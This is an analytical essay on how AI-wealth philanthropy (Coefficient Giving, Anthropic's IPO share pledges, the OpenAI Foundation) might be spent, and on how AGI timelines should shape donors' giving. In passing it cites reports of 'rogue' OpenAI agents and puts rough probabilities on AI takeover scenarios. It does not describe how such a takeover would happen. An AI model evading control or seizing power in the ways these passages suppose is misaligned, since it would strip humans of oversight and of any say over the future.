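This may also explain why the funder's totals are inconsistent. At the start of September, Berger told Smith that Coefficient Giving was on track to give away $2 billion in 2026. According to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*, roughly half of that is a one-off increase for GiveWell's recommended charities. That leaves about $1 billion, which is less than the AI and biosecurity commitments alone. The plan may have grown since the interview.

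Coefficient Giving has also made decisions faster. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Twelve days after his first conversation with the funder, the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman got $10 million to start an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. Staff time is still the main limit on how much Coefficient Giving can do, so it is hiring, asking strong grantees to propose bigger budgets, and looking for people to found new organisations through a programme called Project Tailwind.

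Approving grants quickly means checking them less. In Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, Berger describes much of Coefficient Giving's work as "hits-based giving", in which perhaps 1% of grants produce the value of the whole portfolio. If nobody can tell in advance which grants those will be, another month of investigation adds little, though it may be well worth doing if it would catch an obvious mistake. Coefficient Giving says it still expects to turn down many proposals, including good ones. Outsiders can't easily judge whether it has lowered its standard, and the results of the 2026 grants will take years to appear.

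### How much of the increase is about timelines?

The head of Coefficient Giving's AI and biosecurity grantmaking gives several reasons for the increase. Many experts now think transformative AI could arrive within a few years. The grantmaker's own timelines have also shortened because of rapid progress in capabilities, AI agents that write software, AI companies' revenue and daily experience of using AI. Coefficient Giving also expects new donors and wants organisations to be ready for them. Organisations need time to hire and plan, so money is worth more to them today than in two years.

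The argument about calendar time depends partly on timelines. Suppose an organisation has 20 researchers, can grow by at most half each year, and stops at 100. If it starts growing now, it does about 263 researcher-years of work in five years. If its funder makes it wait two years before growing, it does 135, about half as much, and no later grant can make up the difference. Over fifteen years, the same delay reduces the total work by only 13%. A funder with a long timeline could accept that loss in exchange for two more years of learning what to fund.

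Coefficient Giving expected its total giving to rise by half in 2026, according to BusinessDay. At that rate, its AI commitments would have reached about $530 million. They are on track to exceed $1 billion, so roughly speaking, nearly three-quarters of this year's increase in AI commitments is beyond what they would have gained by growing in line with total giving.

But shorter timelines are only one of the things that set AI apart. More people have good proposals than before, and the new donors are likely to be especially interested in AI. Other areas have also grown very quickly. Biosecurity commitments have more than doubled, though worries about AI may be behind some of that, and the fund for effective giving and careers has nearly three times its 2025 budget, according to Coefficient Giving. In his letter for 2025, Berger listed cuts in government aid, new technologies and years of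 investment in staff as reasons the funder was finding more to support. He also wrote that Good Ventures was eager to give faster. Tuna and Moskovitz may want that partly because they expect advanced AI soon, in which case timelines also explain some of the growth in other causes. The budgets don't show whether shorter timelines explain a third of the rise in AI funding or most of it.

The grantmaker also says that most of the work is worth doing even under long timelines. If so, the choice of projects depends little on timelines, but when to fund them still does. A research group might be worth funding whether AGI arrives in 2030 or 2050, but if it arrives in 2050, a funder could start the group smaller and expand it in 2030, when the funder would know more.

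Short timelines probably have a clearer effect on what one team funds. In 2025 Claire Zabel, a longtime staff member, started a group to work out what Coefficient Giving should do if transformative AI arrives within the next few years. The other AI teams each cover a subject and hedge across different arrival dates. Giving short timelines their own team is a reasonable way for a large funder to handle disagreement about timelines, since it doesn't have to pick one date for the whole portfolio. The team's budget would be a better measure than the total of how much weight the funder puts on early arrival, but Coefficient Giving did not include it in the announcement.

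### What share of its donors' money is it spending?

Outsiders cannot confidently calculate the share of its assets that Coefficient Giving spends each year, because those assets are not public. It directed over $1 billion in 2025, including over $200 million from other donors (Tuna's account, Stanford PACS), which leaves roughly $800 million from Tuna and Moskovitz.

A comparison in Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, implies that Moskovitz had about $10 billion in March 2026. That estimate may leave out money the couple have already put into their foundation. They also invested early in Anthropic. KSL reports that a spokesperson told The New York Times the couple moved their stake into an undisclosed nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting from it personally. That stake could be large, since Anthropic's valuation rose about fourfold between February and November 2026.

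The table shows how much the answer depends on the missing figure. The last column assumes that investments earn 5% a year.

| Total assets | Spending rate in 2025 | Rate in 2026 if all $2 billion is theirs | How long the money lasts at $2 billion a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 8% | 20% | 6 years |
| $20 billion | 4% | 10% | 14 years |
| $40 billion | 2% | 5% | Indefinitely |

Published models' recommended spending rates for a donor who expects AGI within about a decade range from 5% to 35% a year, so these estimates can't show whether the couple are following the advice. Tuna says they are approaching a "spend-down rate", one that will eventually use up their fortune. If so, they either have much less than $40 billion or plan to give considerably more than $2 billion a year. The 2026 rate overstates their usual pace, since Coefficient Giving regards the GiveWell increase as temporary.

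Smaller AI safety funders and advisers include Longview Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Long-Term Future Fund and Founders Pledge. It is hard to find a public rule at any of them that ties yearly spending to AI timelines. Such a rule matters less for these groups than for a foundation with a large endowment, because they mostly advise other donors or pass on their money, and those donors decide when to give. A donor choosing between them still has reason to ask how long a fund would hold her money before granting it.

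### Anthropic's shares

Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each on 18 November 2026, raising a record $81.3 billion and valuing the company at about $1.5 trillion, according to *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026). The shares closed at $97.17 on the first day and were at $87.64 two trading days later. Three separate pools of these shares may go to charity.

| Pool | Value at $83 a share | When the money can move |
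|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $70 billion | No timetable announced |
| Employees' pledged shares and the company's match | About $66 billion | Most by mid-May 2027 |
| Co-founders' pledge | $112 billion | Part around May 2027, the rest by November 2027 |

The total is about $248 billion, or 17% of the company. Anthropic itself estimates roughly 20%, according to The New Indian Express' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund*. The employee figures come from TechCrunch's estimate that staff have pledged $23 billion of stock at $95 a share, which Anthropic would match with another $53 billion. About half the staff take part. Anthropic adds three shares for each share pledged by longer-serving employees and one for each share pledged by newer employees.

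Anthropic announced the Public Benefit Fund in *Investing in the public benefit* (2026). The fund starts with 5% of the company's shares, and the board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by 50% above a set baseline. If the baseline is the offering price, as TechCrunch reported, the board could make the first addition at about $124.50 a share.

The fund is a company that Anthropic wholly owns, not an independent charity. Anthropic says it will not use the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving. The fund might make large donations to ordinary nonprofits or payments to particular groups of people. Anthropic names AI's effects on jobs as one problem the fund could address, but has not said whether it would pay affected workers directly. Anthropic does its AI safety research inside the company, so independent safety groups may not receive much of the $70 billion.

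Anthropic's founders have promised the most but are the least bound by their pledges. The company calls these pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent in its prospectus, and the founders have not settled the amounts, timing or recipients. They also have the longest lock-up, the period after a stock-market debut when insiders may not sell their shares. Theirs lasts 365 days or until shortly after the company reports its results for the third quarter of 2027, whichever comes first.

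Employees can sell sooner, with limits. They could sell 10% of their shares on the first day and may sell another 35% after the first quarterly results, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. After that, most must set the number of shares, the price and the date of a sale in advance, and many must then wait 60 days. Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* describes an earlier version of the prospectus, in which the largest single release was up to 3 billion shares held by employees and other early shareholders. That release was due after the results for the first quarter of 2027 or 180 days after the offering, whichever was earlier.

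These rules limit how quickly even a very worried donor can act. Someone who thinks AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each year would put the chance that it arrives before the founders can sell all their shares at nearly 10%.

Anthropic itself has given very little by comparison. In November it promised $50 million to an account at the San Francisco Foundation for local nonprofits, and the first $500,000 went to a food bank, a shelter and two other groups. It has also committed $200 million to research and action on AI's effects on jobs, $150 million to place early-career workers at nonprofits, and $200 million to a partnership with the Gates Foundation. These sums are separate from the founders' and employees' pledges, and little of the money is for AI safety.

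### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, owns 26% of the company. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, values that stake at $130 billion, while Nan Ransohoff, who leads work on public goods at the payments company Stripe, values it at about $220 billion. The estimates differ because Olson's implies that OpenAI is worth $500 billion, while Ransohoff used the $850 billion valuation current in May 2026.

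The foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion in 2026, which is less than 1% of its assets on either valuation. Rob Reich, a Stanford political theorist who debated Berger in Asterisk, pointed out that it could legally meet this target by putting the money into a donor-advised fund, where it might stay for years. Berger suspected the foundation would say it isn't allowed to do that. Berger expects it to become a private foundation eventually, and American private foundations generally have to pay out about 5% of their assets a year. On Ransohoff's valuation, that would be $11 billion.

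Most of the foundation's wealth is still stock in OpenAI, the company it controls. This could make it awkward for the foundation to sell shares quickly, or to pay for work that might lower their price. Critics quoted by The Chronicle of Philanthropy worry that the stock ties the foundation too closely to OpenAI. They contrast it with California's health insurers, which had to hand their charitable assets to independent foundations before becoming for-profit companies in the 1990s.

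### How much will reach charities each year?

The best-known estimate comes from Ransohoff (2026), in *The third wave of American philanthropy*. She added $220 billion for the OpenAI Foundation, $90 billion for Anthropic's founders and $60 billion for its employees, and assumed that they would want to give away 10% a year:

$370 billion × 10% = $37 billion a year

If both companies doubled in value and the donors aimed for 15%, the total would be around $100 billion. Berger's figure of $40 billion a year doesn't confirm Ransohoff's estimate because, as TNW notes, it is essentially the same calculation. Ransohoff also makes clear that she is estimating what donors intend to spend, and they may spend less if they can't find enough projects they like.

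Others expect much less. Geneva Global's *Surfing the Third Wave of Philanthropy* (2026) approvingly quotes Nick Allardice, who runs the cash-transfer charity GiveDirectly, as saying that very wealthy people typically give about 1.2% of their assets a year. At that rate, Ransohoff's $370 billion would produce only $4.4 billion a year. The journalist Michael Kavate could think of virtually no major billionaires except MacKenzie Scott and Chuck Feeney who had consistently given away 10% or more of their fortunes a year.

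The two rates measure different things, however. The 1.2% is a share of everything rich people own, most of which they have never pledged, while Ransohoff's 10% is a share of money already set aside for charity. Compared with payout rates for other charitable money, 10% is less extreme. By her figures, foundations pay out 5% to 9% a year and donor-advised funds 20% to 25%. A fairer estimate would treat each pool of money separately, as the table does for a year when all the lock-ups have ended, using Anthropic's offering price and Ransohoff's valuation of the OpenAI Foundation.

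| Pool | Assets | Assumed yearly rate | Yearly giving |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | $220 billion | 5%, as for a private foundation | $11 billion |
| Anthropic employees and match | $66 billion | 20%, as for an average donor-advised fund | $13 billion |
| Anthropic co-founders | $140 billion (all their shares) | 1.2%, as for other very wealthy people | $1.7 billion |
| Public Benefit Fund | $70 billion | Nothing until it announces a plan | $0 |

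The total is about $26 billion a year, closer to Ransohoff's estimate than to her critics'. But half of it depends on Anthropic's employees giving from their accounts at the same rate as the average holder. Reich warns that the average is not very informative, because the industry doesn't publish figures for individual accounts and some people leave money in them for a lifetime. If the employees gave away 5% and the OpenAI Foundation stayed at $1 billion, the total would be about $6 billion. The founders could also raise the total, since 10% of what they have pledged would be $11 billion.

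All these figures also depend on two companies' share prices. When Anthropic's fell from about $95 to $87.64 within three trading days, TechCrunch's estimate of its charitable commitments, which excludes the founders, fell by $12 billion.

Only part of the money will go to causes that effective altruists favour. Berger expects well under half of it to follow the advice of existing organisations like his. The Treasury Secretary has said that at least one Anthropic co-founder plans to give to Trump Accounts, a savings programme for American children, KSL reports. But AI safety is a small field, so even 4% of $26 billion would match everything Coefficient Giving expects to commit to it in 2026.

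### Will donors who expect AGI soon hurry?

Reich thinks Anthropic's newly rich employees should give quickly, since their own view of the future implies that money will do less good after AGI. He says they will do so if they have "the courage of their convictions".

The historian Benjamin Soskis told the Associated Press that AI donors feel both extreme peril and great promise, which should make them give more urgently than earlier technology donors, few of whom have given away most of their money. Adam Nash, whose company Daffy provides donor-advised funds to Anthropic's staff, says people who work in AI are already giving. Nash has a commercial reason to be optimistic, and money in a Daffy account has not yet reached a working charity.

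Some evidence points the other way. In February 2026 Anthropic let current and former employees sell up to $6 billion of shares, but Transformer reported that buyers were struggling to find people willing to sell. Many staff apparently thought the company was worth more than its $380 billion valuation, and so far they have been right. An employee who held on until November could give several times as much as one who sold in February. Even if she expects AGI within a few years, she may hold on again next spring, when she may first be able to sell most of her shares.

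## Should large donors save most of their money for the intelligence explosion?

An Anthropic employee who expects AGI soon may have good reason to keep her shares if her money will do more good when AGI is close than it would now. On these grounds, William MacAskill argued in a 2026 conversation with Tom Davidson, his colleague at the research group Forethought, that large donors should invest most of their money and spend it during the intelligence explosion. Manifund, an online platform where donors find projects to fund, replied in August that large donors should spend six to ten times as much before 2030 as MacAskill suggests.

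### What the money could buy

The models that recommend the fastest spending assume that money becomes worthless when AGI arrives. In the conversation, which Forethought describes as early-stage research, MacAskill doesn't accept that assumption.

He also thinks a donor's investments could multiply by 10 to 100, although that depends on other investors having underestimated AI. Waiting does more good than giving now if

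growth in the donor's money × chance she can still use it × (good per dollar then ÷ good per dollar now)

is greater than 1. With tenfold growth and an even chance that she can still use the money, a later dollar has to do at least a fifth as much good as a dollar today.

MacAskill expects later dollars to be useful because they could buy AI labour. A charity that receives $100 million today can afford 500 researchers for a year at $200,000 each, but it may need several years to find them and learn to manage them. If AI systems could do the same work for $2,000 a year each, the same $100 million would pay for 50,000 of them, and they could start immediately. These prices are invented, and AI labour could be much more expensive because companies and governments would be bidding for the same chips. But even expensive AI labour would remove the hiring problem that limits how fast a charity can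 grow.

Research and legal analysis should also become cheap compared with things that AI can't quickly produce more of, such as land. MacAskill and Davidson expect large institutions to adapt slowly, leaving "crazy philanthropic bargains" for a time for anyone who moves faster. They also discuss why the patent system would stop making sense. A patent typically gives an inventor 20 years without competition, which is hard to justify for research that AI could do in an afternoon. A foundation that saw this early might pay for AI to design a drug, then give the formula away.

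Donors could also influence which fields advance first. Human researchers have their own interests and careers, while AI researchers would study whatever someone paid them to study. MacAskill and Davidson suggest biodefence, information security and interpretability, which is the study of what goes on inside AI systems. They also suggest neglected subjects that need no laboratory, such as population ethics and social choice theory (how groups should combine their members' preferences). They worry that only a small elite will have superintelligent medical, financial and strategic advice.

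### How much to spend before 2030

According to Manifund's *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, MacAskill suggested in a draft that a large donor might want to give away 5% of her current philanthropic budget before the end of 2029. Forethought had shown the draft to Manifund and a few others. Manifund thinks the figure should be 30% to 50%. A donor with $10 billion would then give away $3 billion to $5 billion instead of $500 million.

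If we ignore investment growth, MacAskill's figure equals spending about 1.5% of the remaining money each year, and Manifund's equals 10% to 19%. Published models for donors who expect AGI within about a decade give 5% to 35%, so Manifund's proposal is well within their range and MacAskill's is below it. But Manifund still proposes that large donors keep at least half their money until 2030. It gives reasons for spending more but doesn't derive its percentages from them.

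The right share for one donor also depends on how many others follow the same advice. Berger estimates in Asterisk that the philanthropic assets connected with OpenAI and Anthropic are perhaps $400 billion. If all those donors spent 5% by the end of 2029, they would give about $6 billion a year, compared with roughly $36 billion to $59 billion a year if they spent 30% to 50%. MacAskill thinks donors should take the opportunities that exist now, but he estimates these at perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars a year, in which case even 5% from everyone would be too much.

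MacAskill thinks the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors, probably because good opportunities are limited. Someone with $100,000 can give it all to the best project she knows without noticeably reducing the value of the next dollar, but someone who tried to spend $10 billion this year would soon be funding much weaker projects. MacAskill also worries that overspending would attract grifters or distort the field, but small donors don't give enough to cause either problem.

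Manifund replies that donors can find much larger opportunities if they look beyond charities working on existential risk. It expects people to spend $20 billion on the 2026 election and probably a lot more on the 2028 one, and it would like wise leaders to run the American government during an intelligence explosion. Campaigns could certainly absorb the money, but it is much less certain that another billion dollars would produce wiser leaders, and money already in a donor-advised fund can't pay for campaigns. Manifund also suggests giving $100 million to its own grantmaking programme, so it would benefit if donors gave sooner.

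### When everyone else gets rich too

Manifund's main objection is that most future donors who expect an intelligence explosion already own AI shares, so their wealth will grow too while a donor waits. It imagines a donor who could give $1 billion this year and account for half of all philanthropic funding. If she waits for her money to grow tenfold, she will have $10 billion. But Manifund expects another $100 billion a year from people with AI wealth, and if that grows tenfold too, her $10 billion will be part of a $1 trillion pool. Her share will have fallen from 50% to 1%, so if a donor's impact is proportional to her share of total giving, waiting does one-fiftieth as much good as giving now.

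Taken literally, this assumption means that $1 trillion of giving achieves no more than $2 billion, since the shares always add up to 100%. Assuming logarithmic returns is more plausible and gives the same result. An extra dollar then does 1/500 as much good in a pool 500 times larger, so ten times as many dollars do 1/50 as much. The table shows what happens if returns diminish more slowly, with each dollar valued at what the last dollar in the pool achieves.

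| Fall in the value of an extra dollar when total giving doubles | Value of a dollar in the $1 trillion pool compared with one today | Good done by $10 billion later compared with $1 billion now |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (logarithmic) | 1/500 | 1/50 |
| 29% | 1/22 | About half |
| 16% | 1/5 | Twice |
| None | The same | Ten times |

Waiting does more good if each doubling reduces the value of an extra dollar by less than about 23%. One reason MacAskill gives to expect a small fall is that AI labour would let charities use far more money before they ran out of good projects. He also lists considerations against his view, including crowding out by new money and the possibility that a richer world offers worse opportunities.

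In Manifund's example, the donor's share shrinks entirely because new donors arrive, which may happen in the next few years. Her $1 billion is about 1% of the total once the other $100 billion a year arrives, and it stays at 1% if everyone's money then grows tenfold. The example is therefore a good argument for giving before the new donors arrive, but it offers little reason to hurry afterwards. It also has little force for Anthropic's founders, who are among the new donors and can't sell their shares until 2027.

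The loss depends on how much of the new money goes to the same cause. Suppose a donor gives $1 billion to AI safety, everyone else gives another $1 billion, and new donors add $10 billion a year, which is a quarter of what Berger considers a reasonable estimate of their total giving. If everyone's money then grows tenfold, the first donor will give $10 billion out of $120 billion, or 8%. If the new donors add only $1 billion, she will provide a third of the total.

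Berger expects historically large increases in the speed and scale of giving to AI safety, so the lower share is more likely there. Dilution is much smaller for causes that already receive a lot of money. Even an extra $40 billion a year would raise total American charitable giving by less than 10%, and Berger points out that it would only roughly offset the 2025 cuts in American foreign aid.

A reader of Manifund's reply doubted that anyone could count on such high investment returns. Manifund accepted that the gains could be large, but expected philanthropic giving to grow by much more.

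### Selling AI shares to give now

Jeff Kaufman's argument for giving before new money arrives is similar but doesn't require a forecast of investment returns. If a charity raises $2 million this year and expects $20 million next year, and the returns to its spending are logarithmic, an extra dollar does ten times as much good this year as next. A donor who waited would need her money to grow tenfold in twelve months to do the same good.

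His point is weaker if the charity can spend its reserves now and refill them later, because it can then use some of the expected money early. It is strongest for new or obscure groups that nobody has promised to fund.

Some AI safety donors go further and argue that people who own shares in AI companies and plan to give the money away eventually should sell now and donate most of the proceeds. They expect these shares to do best if AI progresses quickly, which is when donors will most regret not having spent more. They also expect the companies and investors who oppose AI regulation to get richer from the same boom. If a donor's money and her opponents' money both grow tenfold, she can't outspend them any more easily than before. Early grants can also grow in value, because a group that hires people this year can train others and raise more money next year.

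Anthropic employees also have financial reasons to sell their shares. AI safety groups already depend heavily on the fortunes of a few companies, above all Anthropic. Employees who want to keep betting on AI can spread their risk by buying shares in Nvidia or Google. Those shares are also easier to sell, though this advantage will shrink as the restrictions on selling Anthropic's newly listed shares expire. Employees may not need to sell before giving, since, as Berger notes, American donors can give shares that have risen in value without paying capital gains tax, and the charity can then sell them.

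The best reply is that a donor may know much more in a year. Suppose she thinks $1 spent now on her favourite project does as much good as $1.70 spent on it a year from now. If she were certain she would never change her mind, she should wait only if she expected a return of more than 70%. But she might discover a much better project in the meantime. If that possibility makes $1.40 of unrestricted money worth as much as $1.70 reserved for today's favourite, she should wait if she expects a return above 40%.

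These numbers are hypothetical, but they show that even when the value of learning is large, saving can still have to pass a very demanding test. Anthropic's shares passed it easily in 2026, but few investments do, and nobody could have been sure in advance that they would. The possibility of learning is also a reason not to lock money up too early. A donor who moves her shares into a donor-advised fund and later decides that political campaigns are the best use of the money can't take it back to fund them.

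However, much of what donors learn in a year comes from grants, so if everyone waits for better information, they will get less of it. This is a reason to fund a range of projects now, especially ones that could resolve a donor's biggest uncertainties, even if she keeps most of her money invested.

### Can AI speed up learning how to give?

Manifund thinks both charities and grantmakers need years of practice. A new organisation has to work out what to do, find a programme that people want, and earn the trust of its staff and of outsiders. Grantmakers improve by reviewing which past grants worked. Manifund doubts that donors can usually move quickly from small sums to huge ones and still give well, and names MacKenzie Scott as the classic example of someone who has made that jump.

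MacAskill has the same worry about his own argument, which he says might fail if learning to give well at a large scale depends on a series of real-world lessons that cognitive labour can't speed up. AI could read every grant report in an hour, but it couldn't make a year-long trial finish sooner. To learn which crops would survive a nuclear winter, for example, someone would still have to grow them under simulated conditions until harvest. If each attempt at a programme takes a year, a charity that starts now can make three attempts before an intelligence explosion in late 2029, while a charity that starts when the explosion does might finish only one before the important decisions have been made.

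This is a strong case for early grants, but they don't clearly require 30% of a donor's money. A hundred pilot projects at $5 million each would cost $500 million, or 5% of a $10 billion fund. The larger figure makes more sense if giving away billions is the skill donors need to practise. Berger thinks AI philanthropy might grow to the size of five Gates Foundations, and regards the Gates Foundation as a precedent for building an organisation of that size. One precedent is encouraging, but it isn't evidence that several donors could do the same within two or three years of each other.

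MacAskill and Manifund disagree less than their percentages suggest. MacAskill divides a donor's options into ordinary grants, investments to fund later grants, and spending now that will help her give more effectively at the crucial time. He thinks the best options are often of the third kind. Manifund largely agrees, but sees little difference between preparatory spending and ordinary grants, because an ordinary grant to a young organisation also prepares it to use more money later. If Manifund is right, much of the spending MacAskill would postpone counts as preparation, which he already wants to fund.

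### Will donors still be in control?

Donors who wait also assume that money will still give people influence. MacAskill suggests that a donor could eventually let an aligned AI run her foundation. Manifund objects that waiting for more capable AI, and then giving it hundreds of billions of dollars to solve alignment, sounds a lot like letting AI take over. Manifund would rather spend while people still have power and use today's AI for the many tasks it can already do.

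The objection is convincing for alignment research. A donor can't safely rely on an aligned AI to work out how to align AI, so people have to make a good deal of progress on it first. The objection is less convincing for grants that a donor would make only if alignment had succeeded, such as paying for wider access to medical advice.

Reich expects money to do less good after AGI for a different reason, which is that abundance may leave fewer causes in need of philanthropy. MacAskill would have to answer that the most important problems of that period aren't shortages of material goods. Forethought's *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures* (2026), an October conversation between MacAskill and his colleague Mia Taylor, discusses this subject, including how donors might spend money after superintelligence exists.

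A donor who waits may also drift away from her values. At Dickens's rough rate of 10% a year, the chance of this is about 27% over three years. To prevent it, MacAskill proposes that donors irrevocably give their money to independent foundations bound by a constitution. Anthropic's founders, by contrast, have made pledges they can revoke. A binding constitution is hard to write when the main reason to wait is that the donor doesn't yet know what the money should do. Strict rules might exclude the best opportunities of the intelligence explosion, while loose ones would let the trustees drift from the donor's values.

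### Survival or a better future

In the comments on *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, one reader quoted a harsher critic, Zvi Mowshowitz, who calls MacAskill's position "bonkers". Mowshowitz expects that by the time a donor who waits is ready to give, she will be dead, humanity will have lost control, or things will be going well and money will be so plentiful that hers hardly matters. In each case, she will have missed the moment when her money could have done the most.

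MacAskill also thinks people may survive and stay in control but end up with a future far worse than it could have been. In that case, some of the most important decisions would still lie ahead. How much this matters depends on how good a surviving future is likely to be without further help. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving, and a typical surviving future is worth 30% of the best possible one. Raising the chance of survival by one percentage point adds 0.01 × 0.3, or 0.3% of the best possible future's value. Raising the value of surviving futures by one percentage point, from 30% to 31%, adds 0.8 × 0.01, or 0.8%. If surviving futures are already worth 90%, the two improvements are about equally valuable, at 0.9% and 0.8%.

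The comparison also depends on which of the two a donor can change, and nobody has good estimates of that. AI safety researchers can at least test some of their methods on current systems, but it is much harder to say how $1 billion would improve a civilisation that doesn't exist yet. That favours spending on survival first, though it is also a reason to keep some money until the alternatives become clearer.

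Even a donor who cares most about the quality of the future can't postpone all her giving. In *Preparing for the intelligence explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) list challenges that an intelligence explosion could bring besides AI takeover, including new weapons of mass destruction, autocracies that rely on AI, races to seize resources in space, and digital beings whose interests might matter morally. They argue that people can't always leave these problems to future AI systems, and suggest work to do now. If a small group could use AI to seize power in the first months of an intelligence explosion, any money meant to prevent that has to take effect before then. The donor therefore has to decide which challenges will come first, and fund work on those before she saves for the rest.

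## Which arrival date should a donor plan for?

A donor who expects AI to automate AI research around 2035 may still do more good by preparing for it to happen in 2027. Her money might achieve several times as much in the earlier case, which could more than make up for that case being less likely. Leverage is how much good a given effort does if a particular timeline turns out to be true, and the value of planning for a date is

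probability of that date × leverage if that date is right

Delaney points out in *What timelines to act on* that people have paid far more attention to the probabilities than to leverage. Estimates of leverage are much rougher, but they can change a donor's choice of project just as easily.

### Why an unlikely early date might matter more

In 2014 Ord argued that people trying to reduce existential risk should first build up their field and choose its direction, and do more of the direct work later. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, gave a reason to start some direct work sooner. Only people working today can do anything about a danger that arrives soon, while many others will have a chance to work on one that is fifty years away.

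He compared AI that arrives within 20 years with AI that arrives in the fifty years after that. Nobody knows how hard AI safety is, so he assumed logarithmic returns, which make an extra year of work worth a tenth as much on a problem that gets ten times as much. The value of preparing for early AI, divided by the value of preparing for late AI, is

(probability of early AI ÷ probability of late AI) × (how much better people can aim work at early AI) × (total work on late AI ÷ total work on early AI)

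Multiplying the median guesses of a few colleagues (0.22 × 1.5 × 10) suggests that preparing for early AI is about 3.3 times as valuable as preparing for later AI, even though they thought early AI was less than a quarter as likely.

Cotton-Barratt then tried the opposite assumption, that work attracts more work and total effort keeps growing exponentially, so a 1% boost to the work done so far stays at 1% however long the wait. The comparison depends on how much work people have already done, and his colleagues guessed that late AI had received three times as much as early AI. The ratio falls to 0.22 × 3, or 0.66, which favours late AI.

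He thought the truth lay somewhere between the two models. The inputs were guesses by five to eight people, and combining everyone's lowest or highest answers gives ratios from 0.1 to 150 in the first model. The guesses also date from a time when early AI seemed unlikely. Someone who thinks AI is as likely to arrive by 2035 as in the following fifty years would get ratios of 15 and 3, so both models would favour planning for early AI.

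Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research makes a similar case today, which Trevor Levin summarises in Coefficient Giving's *Timelines to what?*. If AI takes longer, many more people will work on the problem, including world leaders, and existing projects will have had time to produce results. Donors can also plan better for a near date, because they probably know which companies and countries will build the AI, what methods they will use and who will be in government.

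An early arrival may also be more dangerous, since people would have less time to prepare. Suppose a donor sees a 20% chance of a very early arrival, which would carry a 30% risk of AI takeover, and an 80% chance of a later one, which would carry a 3% risk. The early case then accounts for 6 of the 8.4 percentage points of total risk, or about 71%. But a higher risk makes money more useful only if money can lower it. In Cook and Corlouer's model, extra preparation does little when success is very unlikely.

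### Forethought's reply

MacAskill and Taylor accept much of this in *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?*, a rough Forethought research note from January 2026. They object that the usual argument considers how much a donor can reduce the risk of takeover but ignores how good the future would be if humanity avoided takeover.

They consider three dates by which AI might fully automate AI research. If it happens by the end of 2027, one of today's leading American companies will very likely have done it, progress will probably be very fast afterwards, and governments will have hardly adapted. If it happens by the end of 2035, people will have had years to get used to AI at around today's level, but China may have taken the lead. If it happens by the end of 2045, China and the United States are about equally likely to lead. Progress after automation would probably be slower in that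 case, so people might be able to employ human-level AI workers for some time before superintelligence arrives.

Like MacAskill's case for saving money, their calculation counts both preventing a takeover and improving the futures without one, for example by stopping a coup that relies on AI. If 0 is the value of a future after a takeover and 1 is the best future humanity could achieve, the good a donor does is

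(rise in the chance of avoiding takeover × value of the future without one) + (new chance of avoiding takeover × rise in that value)

The first part is smaller if the people she saves from AI end up living under a permanent dictatorship.

### How good is a future without a takeover?

To estimate this, MacAskill and Taylor assumed that nearly all the value lies in futures close to the best possible one. They then listed four ways of missing such a future and guessed the chance of avoiding each, given that humanity had avoided a takeover and the problems higher up the list. The table gives Taylor's figure first and MacAskill's second.

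| Problem to avoid | AI research automated by 2027 | By 2035 | By 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 people control almost everything | 76%, 80% | 80%, 87% | 75%, 80% |
| Another catastrophe, such as war or a pandemic | 97%, 99% | 96%, 97% | 95%, 96% |
| Too few people with power have good enough values | 57%, 16% | 65%, 20% | 55%, 14% |
| People reflect badly on their values or fail to compromise | 50%, 35% | 55%, 42% | 40%, 40% |
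| Value of the future (the product) | 0.21, 0.044 | 0.27, 0.068 | 0.14, 0.043 |

They conclude that if automation comes in 2035, the future is worth about 30% to 50% more than if it comes in 2027, and 55% to 90% more than if it comes in 2045. Multiplying Taylor's figures for 2045 gives about 0.16 rather than 0.14, which would lower the 90% to around 75%.

The two agree less than these ranges suggest. Taylor thinks a future without a takeover is worth roughly four times as much as MacAskill does. They also think 2045 is worse than 2035 for different reasons. Taylor's estimate falls mostly because of the last problem, as she worries that AI will spread ideologies that corrupt people's values. MacAskill's falls mostly because of the third, as he expects people with good values to have less power if China leads.

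Forethought says a late arrival would be worse mainly because authoritarian governments are gaining influence. Taylor gives China a 10% chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage (a lead big enough to dominate everyone else) in the first scenario, 30% in the second and 50% in the third. Both authors think such a lead would have about a 50% chance of leaving fewer than 20 people in control. Taylor's estimate for an American lead falls from 22% to 7% as the arrival date gets later.

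That 50% is a guess, and it is hard to know how China or the United States will be governed in 2045. If a Chinese lead were no more likely than an American one to put so few people in control, Taylor's chance of avoiding this problem would rise from 79% in 2027 to 92% in 2035 and 94% in 2045. With her other figures unchanged, the advantage of 2035 over 2027 would grow from about 30% to 44%. The paper also mentions an argument in China's favour, that tight state control of information might protect people from the ideologies that worry Taylor.

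Forethought attributes the lower value of a 2027 arrival mainly to extreme concentration of power. But in the table, the last two problems make more difference, although the third problem partly reflects the risk that a slightly larger group, perhaps 100 people, takes control. MacAskill and Taylor say that 2027 could easily have come out best if they had made the estimates on another day. They care more about the general point that donors should consider how good the future would be after a takeover is avoided.

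### Why funders and researchers might choose different dates

If the future is worth 30% to 50% more when automation comes in 2035 than in 2027, planning for 2027 has higher leverage only for someone who could reduce takeover risk by at least that much more if automation came in 2027. MacAskill and Taylor think researchers and policymakers who already know the field and can start immediately could plausibly do this. They advise funders to focus on dates closer to 2035.

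If AI arrives very soon, people are probably scarcer than money. A researcher can change projects quickly, but a funder with billions of dollars has to find organisations that can hire, train and manage new staff. More time lets funders build these organisations gradually. Slower progress also makes it more likely that they could hire AI workers that people can still control. By late 2026, the early scenario was only about a year away, and Anthropic's founders cannot sell all their shares until around November 2027, so their money could do little before then.

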